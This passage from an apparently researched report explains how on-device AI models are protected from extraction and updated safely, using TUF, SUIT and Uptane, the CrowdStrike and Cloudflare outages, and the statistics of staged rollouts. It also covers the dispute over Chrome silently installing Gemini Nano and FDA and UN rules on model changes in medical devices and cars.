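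Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand by renaming its parts, adding meaningless layers or turning it into program code. One tool slowed models by only about 1% but used about 20% more memory and added 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the app. The same researchers later showed that an attacker could defeat it by observing the model while it ran. With their next version, an attacker could extract 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%, but it used 28.1% more memory. Any obfuscated model still has to perform the original calculation, so somebody who watches every step can learn from it.

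A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents even the phone's operating system from reading what runs inside it. Running the whole model in a TEE gives the broadest protection, but many devices have too little protected memory. Recent designs have reduced the overhead, even for language models. Huang and colleagues report that one design increased the wait for the first word of an answer by 5.2 to 28.3% and slowed the rest by 1.3 to 4.9%.

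Other designs protect only some of the model's layers and leave the rest in ordinary memory. The choice of layers matters because makers often build a private model by adapting a public one, and an attacker can use the public version to help reconstruct the protected part. Some systems disguise the weights before sending them to a fast but unprotected chip, but researchers have broken one disguise by comparing the disguised weights with public ones. Setting up such a system can also take a lot of work. Nayan and colleagues had to split models, generate weights for the protected part and write separate programs for the protected and unprotected parts.

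TEEs may also fail against physical attacks. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary with its calculations, so someone with the right equipment can sometimes infer the weights from measurements. Masking defends against this by splitting each sensitive value into random pieces. Oesch and colleagues cite an implementation in which masking multiplied a combined measure of chip area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4. That increase is hard to justify in a snack machine, though it might be acceptable in a military drone.

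Oesch and colleagues advise makers to assume that someone will eventually extract a model and to limit what else that person gains. Giving each device its own key prevents one stolen key from unlocking the other devices. A maker could install slightly different models on different devices, so that a trick that works on one might fail on another. It is still unclear how well this works, and the maker would have to test every variant.

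Keeping a model secret does not by itself prevent someone from altering it. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that checking each file's hash when the device loads it would have caught all their edits with little overhead. The check has to run where the attacker cannot alter it, and it should cover the thresholds as well as the weights. Signed updates protect the package during delivery, and attestation can let another party verify what the device has loaded.

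Models and data on old devices need protection too. If a maker encrypts the model on each device with a different key, the operator can make the stored copy unreadable by destroying that key before selling or scrapping the machine. The operator also has to erase any logs and personal data that the key does not cover. Switching a machine off is not enough, as Mappedin's old server showed. If a broken kiosk cannot erase its storage, somebody has to remove or destroy it. None of these steps affects copies that a thief has already made.

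Some chips can erase their keys automatically when they detect tampering. This protects a stolen device, but it also lets an attacker disable a device by tampering with it. Oesch and colleagues warn that a false alarm could shut down a heart monitor when a patient needs it.

### When extraction helps the public

Independent researchers can examine a model with the same methods a competitor could use to steal it. Agyemang and colleagues converted 155 compiled Apple models into a form they could run with ordinary developer tools. They also wrote ten phishing messages and tested them on three families of Apple's text-message classifiers. The classifiers labelled eight or nine of the messages "Transactional", the label for messages about orders and payments.

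The test was small, and the researchers did not check where an iPhone would have placed the messages. The filter also seems designed to catch advertising, not fraud. But a user who relied on it to stop phishing would want to know the results, which the researchers could get because the models were readable. The researchers published their measurements without redistributing Apple's weights.

A perfect TEE would have kept out these researchers as well as the thieves. A maker could instead let outsiders submit test inputs or inspect a copy under supervision, but the maker would then control who could look and on what terms. An engineer with a readable copy of the software from the vending machine at the University of Waterloo could have checked the claims in the companies' letters about how it processed faces, but not the claims about what Invenda kept in the cloud.

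## How does a new model reach thousands of devices, and how does that go wrong?

A signature protects a model package on its way to a device, but it doesn't rule out faults in the package itself. Most changes to an on-device model come from its maker, who signs them properly. A retail chain might receive a new age estimator one evening and have it on every checkout by morning, so the update system has to limit the damage from a faulty package as well as block packages from anyone but the maker. Engineers have good defences against forged updates, but the two large failures described below, at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and the internet company Cloudflare in 2025, both began with genuine files that the companies sent everywhere at once.

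### The steps of an update

Suppose a maker wants to replace version 12 of a checkout's age-check package with version 13. A careful update goes like this:

1. The maker builds the package from the weights, input processing, thresholds and settings, and tests it on the same kind of checkout.
2. The maker writes a manifest, a short file that gives the package's hash, its version number and the devices it suits, and signs it.
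3. The maker publishes the manifest and the package on a server.
4. The checkout downloads the manifest and checks the signature, the version number and whether the package suits its hardware. It then downloads the package and compares its hash with the one in the manifest.
5. The checkout installs version 13 in a spare part of its storage and leaves version 12 where it is.
6. The checkout tests version 13 on a few saved pictures with known answers.
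7. The checkout switches to version 13 by changing one small setting that determines which copy it loads.
8. If version 13 crashes or fails a later check, the checkout rolls back to version 12.

Keeping two copies protects against power cuts as well as bad models. If the power fails during installation, version 12 is still complete and the checkout can start with it.

The test in step 6 can be short and still catch the worst failures, such as the compilation error that left one model with 0.5% accuracy. But with only 20 saved pictures, it could not detect a drop in accuracy from 75% to 73%.

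The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to sign configuration files as well as models, and to have devices verify both before loading them. It also suggests an alert whenever a version or hash changes, which would let a shop's head office notice an unannounced update.

### Why one signature is not enough

An attacker who controls a shop's network can answer the checkout's requests in place of the maker's server. The attacker cannot forge the maker's signature, but can send version 9, which a photograph on a phone can fool and whose two-year-old signature is still valid. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the current manifest for version 12, so the checkout never learns that version 13 exists. In a mix-and-match attack, the checkout receives files that the maker never published together, such as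 new weights with an old threshold. If the maker has a single signing key, anyone who steals it can install anything.

The Update Framework (TUF), begun in 2009, is an open specification for update systems that withstand these attacks. It divides the authority to approve an update among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file.

| Role | What its file contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
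| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Lasting control by someone who has stolen another role's keys, because root can replace them |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Forged or altered packages, and endless downloads that fill the device's storage |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Mixing files from different dates, or going back to an old one |
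| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file, with an early expiry date | Hiding a new version by repeating old files |

The checkout leaves the factory with the root keys. When it looks for an update, it downloads the small timestamp file first. If the snapshot has not changed, it can stop there. Otherwise it fetches the snapshot, checks that no version number has gone down, and fetches the targets file and the package. If the timestamp file expires after a day, an attacker can hide version 13 for about a day before the checkout detects a problem.

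The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that a server has to re-sign the timestamp file automatically and often, so the timestamp key stays online, where it is most likely to be stolen. That key cannot approve a package, because the specification forbids online keys for any role that devices trust to approve the files they install. The specification also calls for the root keys to be kept offline.

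A role can also require several signatures. Suppose three employees each hold a targets key, any two of them must sign, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. The advantage largely disappears if all three keys are in the same desk drawer.

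TUF cannot guarantee that an update arrives, because an attacker on the network can always block the download. It ensures only that the device can detect a problem, and leaves the response to whoever writes the device's software. After a week offline, a kiosk's timestamp will also have expired, but the kiosk should presumably keep working. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Implementations can also be faulty. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in one version of TUF's own software that let an attacker force devices to install older files.

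A device can deliberately return to an older version, as in step 8, and still be protected against rollback attacks if it keeps version 12 as a local fallback until version 13 is confirmed to work. If the maker discovers a fault later, it can publish version 12's weights again in a package numbered 14, which devices will accept because its number is higher.

### Small devices and vehicles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing standards called SUIT for updating small connected devices. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a manifest that a simple device can follow like a script. Each command either checks a condition, such as whether a hash matches, or carries out an action, such as copying data. The device first checks that the update is compatible with it. This stops an attack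 described in *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021), in which someone sends a device a genuine update meant for an incompatible one.

The IETF has published SUIT's overall architecture. The manifest format was still a draft in June 2026, at its thirty-seventh revision, but makers can already use it. According to *TinyML Security* (2024), one implementation takes up about 55 kilobytes of storage, including the networking and cryptography. The paper also describes Minerva, an update system for tiny models that sent updates unencrypted and relied on checksums. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the package can calculate a new one.

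Some sensors collect their own energy and may lose power halfway through an update. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) compares two update methods for such devices. The older one gathers a whole block of new code in working memory and starts the block again after every power failure. On a device that stored its energy in a 10-millifarad capacitor, the older method never finished, while the newer one, which saves its progress, finished in about 1.35 seconds.

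Uptane adapts TUF's roles to vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. One repository holds the approved software, and a second, the director, chooses what each vehicle should install. A computer with enough capacity checks both repositories, so an attacker who takes over the director cannot make it install software that the first repository never approved. The threats Uptane lists range from an attacker reading an update to an attacker controlling the vehicle.

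### What is different about models

The spare copy in step 5 needs a lot of storage when the model is large. Two copies of a 4.27-gigabyte language model, the size of the one Chrome installs, take up more than 8.5 gigabytes. Sending one copy to each of 1,000 kiosks means transferring 4.27 terabytes, and each kiosk would need almost an hour on a 10-megabit connection. A maker can save storage by deleting the old model before installing the new one, but the device then has nothing to roll back to.

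Adapters are much smaller, but each one works only with the base model it was trained for. Apple let app developers train adapters for the language model in OS 26, its 2025 operating systems. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter is about 160 megabytes, and developers had to train a separate one for each version of the base model. Apple recommended keeping the adapters on a server so that each phone could download only the one it needed.

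Apple documentation quoted by Blake Crosley warns that an app without a compatible adapter will produce a runtime error. In August 2025, a developer reported this problem on the Apple Developer Forums. The adapter had trained successfully, but a test version of macOS would not load it because the base models did not match. This was inconvenient but much safer than running the mismatched pair, which might have produced fluent but slightly worse answers.

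A maker who controls every part can avoid such mismatches. SUIT lets a manifest name a "component set", a group of parts that the device must update together. But on a phone, Apple supplies the base model and another company supplies the adapter, so one company's update can disable the other's feature. Apple stopped supporting adapters as of OS 27, according to a reply to a developer who asked for a new toolkit in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*.

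A faulty model may also keep running and give worse answers, which is harder to detect than a crash. The CrowdStrike outage was obvious to everyone, but it is still the clearest example of what happens when a company sends a faulty data file to all its devices at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent the Windows version a new content file that defined the suspicious behaviour to look for. The file contained configuration data, not program code or an AI model.

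CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature whose definition listed 21 input fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20. The company had added the feature in February to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The mismatch did no harm for months because every content file used a wildcard for the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests also used a wildcard for that field.

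One of the two sets of instructions added on 19 July was the first to look for something specific in the 21st field. A checking program approved it because the program was also built for 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it went past the end of the list into memory that did not hold a valid value. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer.

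CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were offline during that time were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The affected devices included public machines. SBS's *Microsoft reveals number of devices affected by CrowdStrike-related outage* shows a supermarket self-checkout in Australia with a blue error screen, and GeekWire photographed an affected airline display at Seattle's airport.

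Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that this had to be done by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again. Repairing a self-checkout or an airport display this way can require a technician's visit.

Because the file really did come from CrowdStrike, a better signature scheme would not have helped, but several ordinary precautions would have. The company has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and tests that put a specific value in every field. It now releases content files in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The file crashed computers so reliably that a first stage of a few dozen would probably have revealed the problem.

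CrowdStrike handled its AI models more cautiously than the content file that caused the outage. The sensor's AI models arrive only as part of program code releases, which CrowdStrike already rolled out in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

### Would faulty weights do the same?

Model weights, like the content file, are data that an existing program reads. A company can send out either one without changing the program, so it is tempting to skip the tests and staged rollout that new code goes through.

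The comparison holds less well for the crash. A model trained on 21 inputs that receives only 20 has the same kind of mismatch, but inference software usually checks the dimensions and refuses to run. If the dimensions are right but the values are wrong, the program still runs and produces a bad answer. Most models also run in ordinary programs outside the kernel, so if one crashes, the rest of the machine normally keeps working.

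That makes recovery easier, because a checkout that is still online can download a correction, but it also makes the fault harder to notice. CrowdStrike found and withdrew its file in little more than an hour because computers were failing all over the world, but an age estimator that approves too many 17-year-olds might do so for months before anyone notices.

### A faulty classifier update at Cloudflare

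Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites. One of its machine-learning models scores every request to indicate whether it came from a person or a bot, which is an automated program. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the characteristics of a request that it considers. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its entire network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

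On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the faulty file exceeded the software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). At first only part of the database had changed, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers initially suspected an attack. They restored most traffic at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the failures began, by sending out an earlier version of the file.

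Cloudflare was moving its customers between two versions of its traffic software at the time, and both received the same file. The newer version failed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away many human visitors, while websites that ignored the scores were unaffected. If all customers had been using the older version, Cloudflare might have taken longer to discover the problem.

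Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) later described the incident as a failed rollout of its bot-detection classifier. That is a fair description of an update to the model package, although the original account mentions a change only to the feature list, not the weights. The incident happened on servers, so it is only indirect evidence about kiosks. Detailed accounts of failed model updates on kiosks and phones are hard to find, but such failures may not be rare, because makers have little reason to publicise a fall in accuracy that nobody else has noticed.

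Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare already released new program code gradually but sent configuration data everywhere at once. Less than three weeks later, another instant configuration change, unrelated to the bot model, took down 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare sent these changes quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. But even a security company can usually wait a few minutes to see whether the first machines crash, and updates to a supermarket's age estimator are rarely so urgent.

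Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if its measurements show a problem. It also decided in advance what each system should do with a file it cannot read. The system first tries to "fail stale", which means continuing with the last good version. If there is none, it either fails open and carries on without the check, or fails closed and stops the activity. Cloudflare chose to fail open for its bot detector so that websites stay available. An age check with no working model should fail closed and call an employee, because failing open would let anyone buy alcohol.

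### How many devices should go first?

In a staged rollout, the maker sends an update to a small group of devices and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), CISA and the FBI recommend this approach in their joint guidance on safe deployment. The Centre cited the CrowdStrike outage when it published the guidance.

The right size for the first group depends on how common a fault the maker wants to catch. Let p be the probability that a fault hits any one device, and n the number of devices in the group. Each device escapes with probability 1 − p. If the devices fail independently, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

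P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a fault that hits 1 device in 1,000, a group of 3,000 gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.950, or about 95%. Smaller groups do much worse:

| Devices in the first group | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

If a fault affects a fraction p of devices, a group of n devices has a 95% chance of including at least one affected device when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. Detecting a fault that hits 1 device in 100 therefore takes a group of about 300, and detecting one that hits 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

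In a fleet of 100,000 devices, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 would hit about 100. A first group of 3,000 would contain about three of those, and stopping the rollout there would keep the fault from reaching the other 97. An operator with 500 kiosks cannot form a group that large, but could expect the fault to hit at most one of them.

The calculation assumes that somebody recognises the first failure when it happens. The number of connected CrowdStrike sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. In a group of 3,000 devices, that is 30 devices, which would easily hide three new failures. The maker needs error reports that include the model version, or a similar group of devices still running the old version for comparison.

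### Faults that the first group misses

Silent errors break that assumption. Let d be the probability that anyone notices and reports the fault on an affected device. The chance of hearing about it becomes

P = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

Suppose the fault makes 1 checkout in 1,000 misjudge ages, and there is a 1% chance that a customer's complaint reaches the maker. A group of 3,000 now has only a 3% chance of revealing the fault, and the maker would need about 300,000 devices to reach 95%. If nobody can notice the fault, d is zero and a group of any size would miss it.

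Some silent faults make every device slightly worse, and the maker can look for these by comparing averages. Suppose version 12 sends 20% of shoppers to an employee and version 13 sends 22%. A standard formula gives the number of age checks needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500.

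At 50 checks a day, 100 checkouts with each version would collect enough data in two days. The maker should choose the checkouts at random or use both versions in the same shops. Otherwise, a difference in customers could look like a difference in models.

Even this comparison fails if the errors cancel out. If version 13 wrongly approves some 17-year-olds and wrongly stops the same number of 30-year-olds, it will send just as many shoppers to the staff as before. A device that stores both versions can run both on each picture and record how often they disagree, while only version 12 makes the decision. Staff can then check the ages of some shoppers on whom the versions disagreed. Running both takes extra computing time, but the device can delete the picture as soon as both models have finished.

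The first group of devices to get an update can also miss faults that affect only rare hardware. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 devices have an unusual chip on which version 13 always fails. A random group of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but first groups are seldom random. CrowdStrike starts with its own staff, and Cloudflare with its employees' traffic. If every device in the maker's offices is a recent model, a test there can't reveal a fault on old chips, however many devices it includes. The first devices to connect are also a poor sample, because they leave out those that are often offline.

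The maker can solve this by choosing some devices of every hardware type. A fault that affects every device of a type will show up on the first one tested. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one in ten devices of a type, the maker needs to test 29 devices of that type. With 50 hardware types, the total is 1,450 devices, less than half the size of the random group. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* notes that, under the joint guidance, makers should consider the diversity of platforms and devices when they plan a release. To do so, the maker has to know what hardware is in its fleet.

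Other faults appear only when conditions change. CrowdStrike's mismatch was in the sensor version it released in stages in February, but went unnoticed until a content file used the 21st field in July. An age estimator installed in June may not have to assess many customers in hats and scarves until December, after the maker has judged the rollout a success. If the checkout still has the old version in storage, the shop can go back to it without waiting for a download.

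## Who decides when the model changes?

In a staged rollout, the maker decides what to change, which devices go first and when to stop, but a device's owner may want a say too. A shop might want to try a new age estimator on one checkout before the others, and a home user might not want a language model at all. Google's Chrome browser is the best-documented case of a company installing and replacing a model on other people's computers, and in 2026 it led to a public argument about whether Google should have asked first.

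### The browser profile that nobody touched

On 23 April 2026 Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist, lawyer and privacy campaigner, created a new Chrome profile on an Apple computer for an automated audit of 100 websites. A profile is the folder where Chrome keeps one user's settings and data. The audit program opened each page, waited five minutes and moved on, without typing or clicking. By 29 April the profile contained a 4-gigabyte file with the weights of Gemini Nano, which Hanff had not requested.

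In *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, on his website That Privacy Guy, Hanff reconstructed the installation from the log that Apple's operating system keeps of every file that programs create, change or delete. Chrome created a folder for the model at 16:38:54 on 24 April and moved the finished weights file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's own records listed the model version as 2025.8.8.1141 and showed that Chrome had checked the computer's graphics hardware and memory to decide whether the computer could run the model. If the version number begins with a date, the model was more than eight months old when Chrome installed it.

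This is strong evidence that Chrome installed the model without asking, because the operating system's log matches Chrome's records and is independent of them. It is weaker evidence of how many people were affected. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding the file on one of its reporter's Macs but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. Chipp.in, a technology news site, also found no model on a computer with Chrome's on-device AI switched on. Hanff's figure of 500 million devices is an assumption, since Google has not published the number.

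The test also doesn't show what started the download. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), a guide for web developers last updated in November 2026, the download normally begins when a website first requests the model. In a new profile with Chrome's scam detection active, however, a website that only checks whether the model is available can trigger the download shortly after the profile starts. Hanff's profile was new and was visiting one website after another, so a page in his audit may have triggered it. He attributes the download to a setting that Google switched on remotely, which is also possible, but under either explanation nobody using the computer had asked for the model.

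According to Google's guide, Chrome will download the model when a web page asks for a feature that needs it. Black Dot Research, a fact-checking organisation, accepts that Chrome installs the model automatically but finds no support for the claim that any website can trigger this. In *Is Google Chrome downloading an AI model onto devices without user consent?*, it reasons that web pages cannot access the mechanism Chrome uses to install its own components. This is correct as far as security goes, because a page cannot choose what Chrome installs, but it does not rule out the kind of request Google describes.

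### How Chrome replaces the model

Chrome looks for a new version of the base model each time the browser starts, and for new adapters every day. It keeps using the old model while it downloads the new one, then switches without a pause, which Google calls hot swapping. A new base model always needs new adapters. Google can also replace the adapters alone, so a feature may behave differently even though the base model has not changed.

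A person can look up the installed version of Chrome's model on an internal page, chrome://on-device-internals, but a website's code cannot. A company that builds a web app on the model therefore cannot record which version gave each answer. It could send the model a few fixed test questions every day and compare the answers, but this would catch only changes that affect those questions.

Chrome's control over its built-in model is awkward for kiosks, many of which are ordinary computers showing a web page. A kiosk that leaves its browser open for months may keep an old base model all that time, since Chrome checks for a new one only at start-up. Chrome also deletes the model when the disk is nearly full, even if someone is using it. An operator who wants to keep a particular version would do better to install a separate model and manage its updates directly.

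The owner also pays for the download. Every update to the base model is a complete new copy, because Google considers it too slow to calculate and apply the differences between such large files. Hanff estimates that sending 4 gigabytes uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours and causes 0.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions, or 30,000 tonnes for 500 million devices. The true increase may be much lower, because network equipment uses a good deal of electricity even when nobody is downloading, but it recurs with each update.

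Hanff also worried about people with limited data allowances. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that Google's help page now lists an unmetered connection and about 20 gigabytes of free disk space as requirements. The first requirement addresses much of Hanff's concern, although a laptop connected to a mobile router may not detect that the connection is metered.

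### Refusing the model and deleting it

In a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google answered Hanff by saying that in February it had begun rolling out a setting that removes the model and prevents further downloads and updates. Hanff had written that the only ways to keep the model off were experimental settings, company policy tools or uninstalling Chrome. Engadget concluded that he had missed Google's setting, but Android Authority's reporter could not find it on a Mac in May.

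Hanff replied that the switch appeared only after Chrome had installed the model. His evidence does not fully establish this, because Chrome's records showed that one remote setting controlled both the download and the display of the switch, so the model and the switch may have arrived together. The order makes little difference for most people, who would not look for a switch to refuse a model they had not heard of.

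The accounts conflict most clearly about what happens when somebody deletes the file by hand.

| Question | Hanff | Google | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Chrome ask before installing the model? | No | Its statement mentions only the off switch | Engadget also found that Chrome did not ask |
| Could users refuse it in the ordinary settings? | No | Yes, through a switch introduced from February 2026 | Engadget described the switch, but Android Authority's reporter did not have it |
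| Does the file return after deletion? | Yes, repeatedly | The developer guide denies automatic re-downloading, while the help page warns that deletion does not prevent future downloads | The file returned within minutes on a reporter's Mac |

Hanff bases his claim about deletion on other people's reports from Windows computers, not on his own test. Engadget's reporter deleted the file, and it came back several minutes later. Google's developer guide states that Chrome "does not automatically re-download the model", but the passage is about cases where Chrome removes the model, for example to free disk space. Chrome then downloads it again only when a website requests it. Both accounts can be true if a website or a Chrome feature requested the model soon after the reporter deleted it, but Engadget did not record what triggered the new download.

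Owners can refuse the model by using the off switch, but not by deleting the file. The switch turns off every feature that uses the model, so a person who objects to writing suggestions also loses the model's help in detecting scams. It does not control the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar, which sends queries to Google's servers. Somebody could turn off the local model, believing this disables AI in the browser, and then type a private question into AI Mode.

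An earlier version of Chrome's settings page said that the models ran on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Hanff noticed that Google had removed those words, and suggested that they had been false, that the system was about to change, or that lawyers had advised against the promise. The explanation may be more ordinary. Google says scam detection combines Gemini Nano, which examines a suspicious page on the computer, with cloud services, so the old wording could have been accurate about the model but misleading about the feature. Google has not publicly explained the change, so this is also a guess.

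### The argument from EU privacy law

Hanff's main legal argument relies on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners. It requires a person's consent before anyone stores information on that person's device or reads information already there. The rule covers any information, not just personal data, so it appears to cover a file of model weights. The main exception is for storage that is strictly necessary to provide a service the person has explicitly requested. Hanff points out that Chrome works without the file and that many people who receive it have never used the features it supports.

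Google's best answer is that the model is part of a browser people chose to install, and that it protects them. Some scam sites hide their real content from Google's automated checkers, but a model on the computer can examine the page the user sees. Shah (2026) reports in *Google defends 4GB background AI downloads amid privacy backlash* that Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, made the security argument publicly. Reading the law so strictly also raises a practical problem. In the same few minutes as the model, Chrome unpacked an updated list of website certificates that browsers should no longer trust. If every such file needed consent, people would face constant requests, and some would refuse updates that keep them safe.

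That objection works for a small security file but not very well for Gemini Nano. Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs low and lets users switch it off, so it is hard to argue that the model is strictly necessary for browsing. Someone who clicks on a writing feature may in effect have requested the model, but someone who has only opened a web page has not. On the wording of Article 5(3), Hanff has the stronger case, at least for people who never used one of these features. His argument that the installation also breaches the EU's general data protection law is less direct, because the weights file contains no information about the computer's owner.

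No regulator is known to have ruled on Chrome's download. The closest thing to an official response concerns a different product, Anthropic's Claude desktop app. In April 2026 Hanff complained to Malta's data protection commissioner that the app had written small configuration files into several browsers' folders without consent. According to replies Hanff published, the commissioner transferred the complaint to Ireland, where Anthropic has its European subsidiary, and explained that Malta's powers under the ePrivacy rules cover only companies established in Malta. The commissioner later advised him to take the ePrivacy part to the Irish authority himself. Hanff says that authority had refused an earlier complaint of his because he did not live in Ireland.

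The commissioner did not decide whether the app had broken the law. A Maltese complaint about Chrome could face the same difficulty if Google has no establishment in Malta. Other EU countries have implemented the directive differently, so a regulator elsewhere might be able to act.

Websites' use of the model raises a separate consent question. Hanff (2026) reported in a social media post on 7 October that about 30% of 100 leading English-language sites were using Chrome's AI functions for Google advertising or for fingerprinting (recognising a device by its combination of technical features). Such fingerprinting is plausible because a site can infer something about a computer's hardware from whether it can run the model. Hanff does not explain in the post how he distinguished fingerprinting from an ordinary check that a feature would work, so the 30% figure needs confirmation.

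### Windows, Android and Apple

Microsoft supplies local models for its Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip, as separate components through Windows Update. An owner can pause updates, and a company's IT department can hold them back across all its computers. Each component has its own version number, which appears in the update history. This gives owners a clearer record of model changes than Chrome does, although the version number does not show how the model's answers have changed.

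Android keeps Gemini Nano in a shared system service called AICore, which Google updates separately from the phone's operating system. The AICore version number displayed on a phone identifies the service, not the model. If a phone's summaries get worse, its owner has no simple way to find out whether the model changed. The companies whose apps use the model have no control over the update either.

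Apple ties its main language model to the operating system. iPhone owners can turn off Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. Cuevas estimates in *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model* that turning it off on a Mac frees 7 gigabytes. Owners can also put off a system update, and organisations that manage employees' iPhones can delay one for up to 90 days. But postponing an update to keep the old model also postpones the update's security fixes. Once they have updated, owners usually can't go back, because Apple soon stops authorising installations of the older system.

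None of these companies lets ordinary users choose an earlier model. This is a minor nuisance for someone using a writing aid, but it matters much more to a business that has tested its app with one version and then finds that its customers have another. Such a business can include its own model in the app, but this makes the download bigger and makes the business responsible for fixing the model.

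### Medical devices: agreeing the changes in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily be such a change. Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes its future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

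The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the specific modifications, and "improve the model over time" would not be specific enough. The second is a protocol for making the modifications, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

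The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which proposed an early form of this approach, gives the example of a phone app that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help a dermatologist decide whether they are benign or malignant. The company knows it will want to support more phones, so it includes this change in the plan, with a test for each new camera. When a new phone comes out, the company collects photographs, runs the test and compares the results with the agreed pass mark. If the app passes, the company can release the update and document it. If the app fails, the company cannot use the plan to release the update.

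Later the company decides to offer the app directly to patients, to tell them whether to see a dermatologist. This change is outside the plan and needs a new FDA review, even if the same model works on the same phones, because the users and the consequences of an error are different. A dermatologist can overrule a bad result, but a patient who is falsely reassured may never make an appointment.

The test for each new phone is useful because the same model can give different answers with different phones' cameras. But the plan is an agreement between the company and the regulator. The FDA expects companies to tell users about the changes, but the plan does not give hospitals a veto. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the company's test has to negotiate the right to try the update first, preferably before it buys the device.

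### Cars: approving the update process

Under United Nations Regulation 156, which came into force in 2021, an authority certifies that a carmaker has a sound system for managing software updates, rather than approving a list of future changes. The carmaker then has to work out whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's legal approval. The EU has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

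Suppose a carmaker retrains the model that finds lane markings for a steering system. It first identifies which vehicles have compatible hardware and software, then checks whether the new model could affect the steering functions the authority approved. If the change affects the approval, the carmaker has to go back to the authority before releasing the update. Under an FDA plan, a change this important could go ahead without another application if the plan described it and the model passed the agreed tests.

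Before installing an over-the-air update, the carmaker must tell the driver what the update is for, how it will change the vehicle's functions and how long it should take. The car must have enough power to finish the installation. If driving during the installation would be unsafe, the carmaker must make sure the car cannot be driven. If the update fails or stops halfway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

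The regulation also gives approved software an identification number that an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. The number changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. Unlike a hash, it can stay the same when the model changes, provided the carmaker correctly decides that a small retraining does not affect the approval. An investigator trying to explain a crash would therefore also need the records that the regulation requires the carmaker to keep.

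These rules give drivers a right to information, but no general right to keep the old model. They provide for a return to the previous version when an installation fails, but not when a driver thinks the new steering is worse. That is defensible for steering, because an owner who turns down a safety fix can endanger other people on the road.

### Control after the sale

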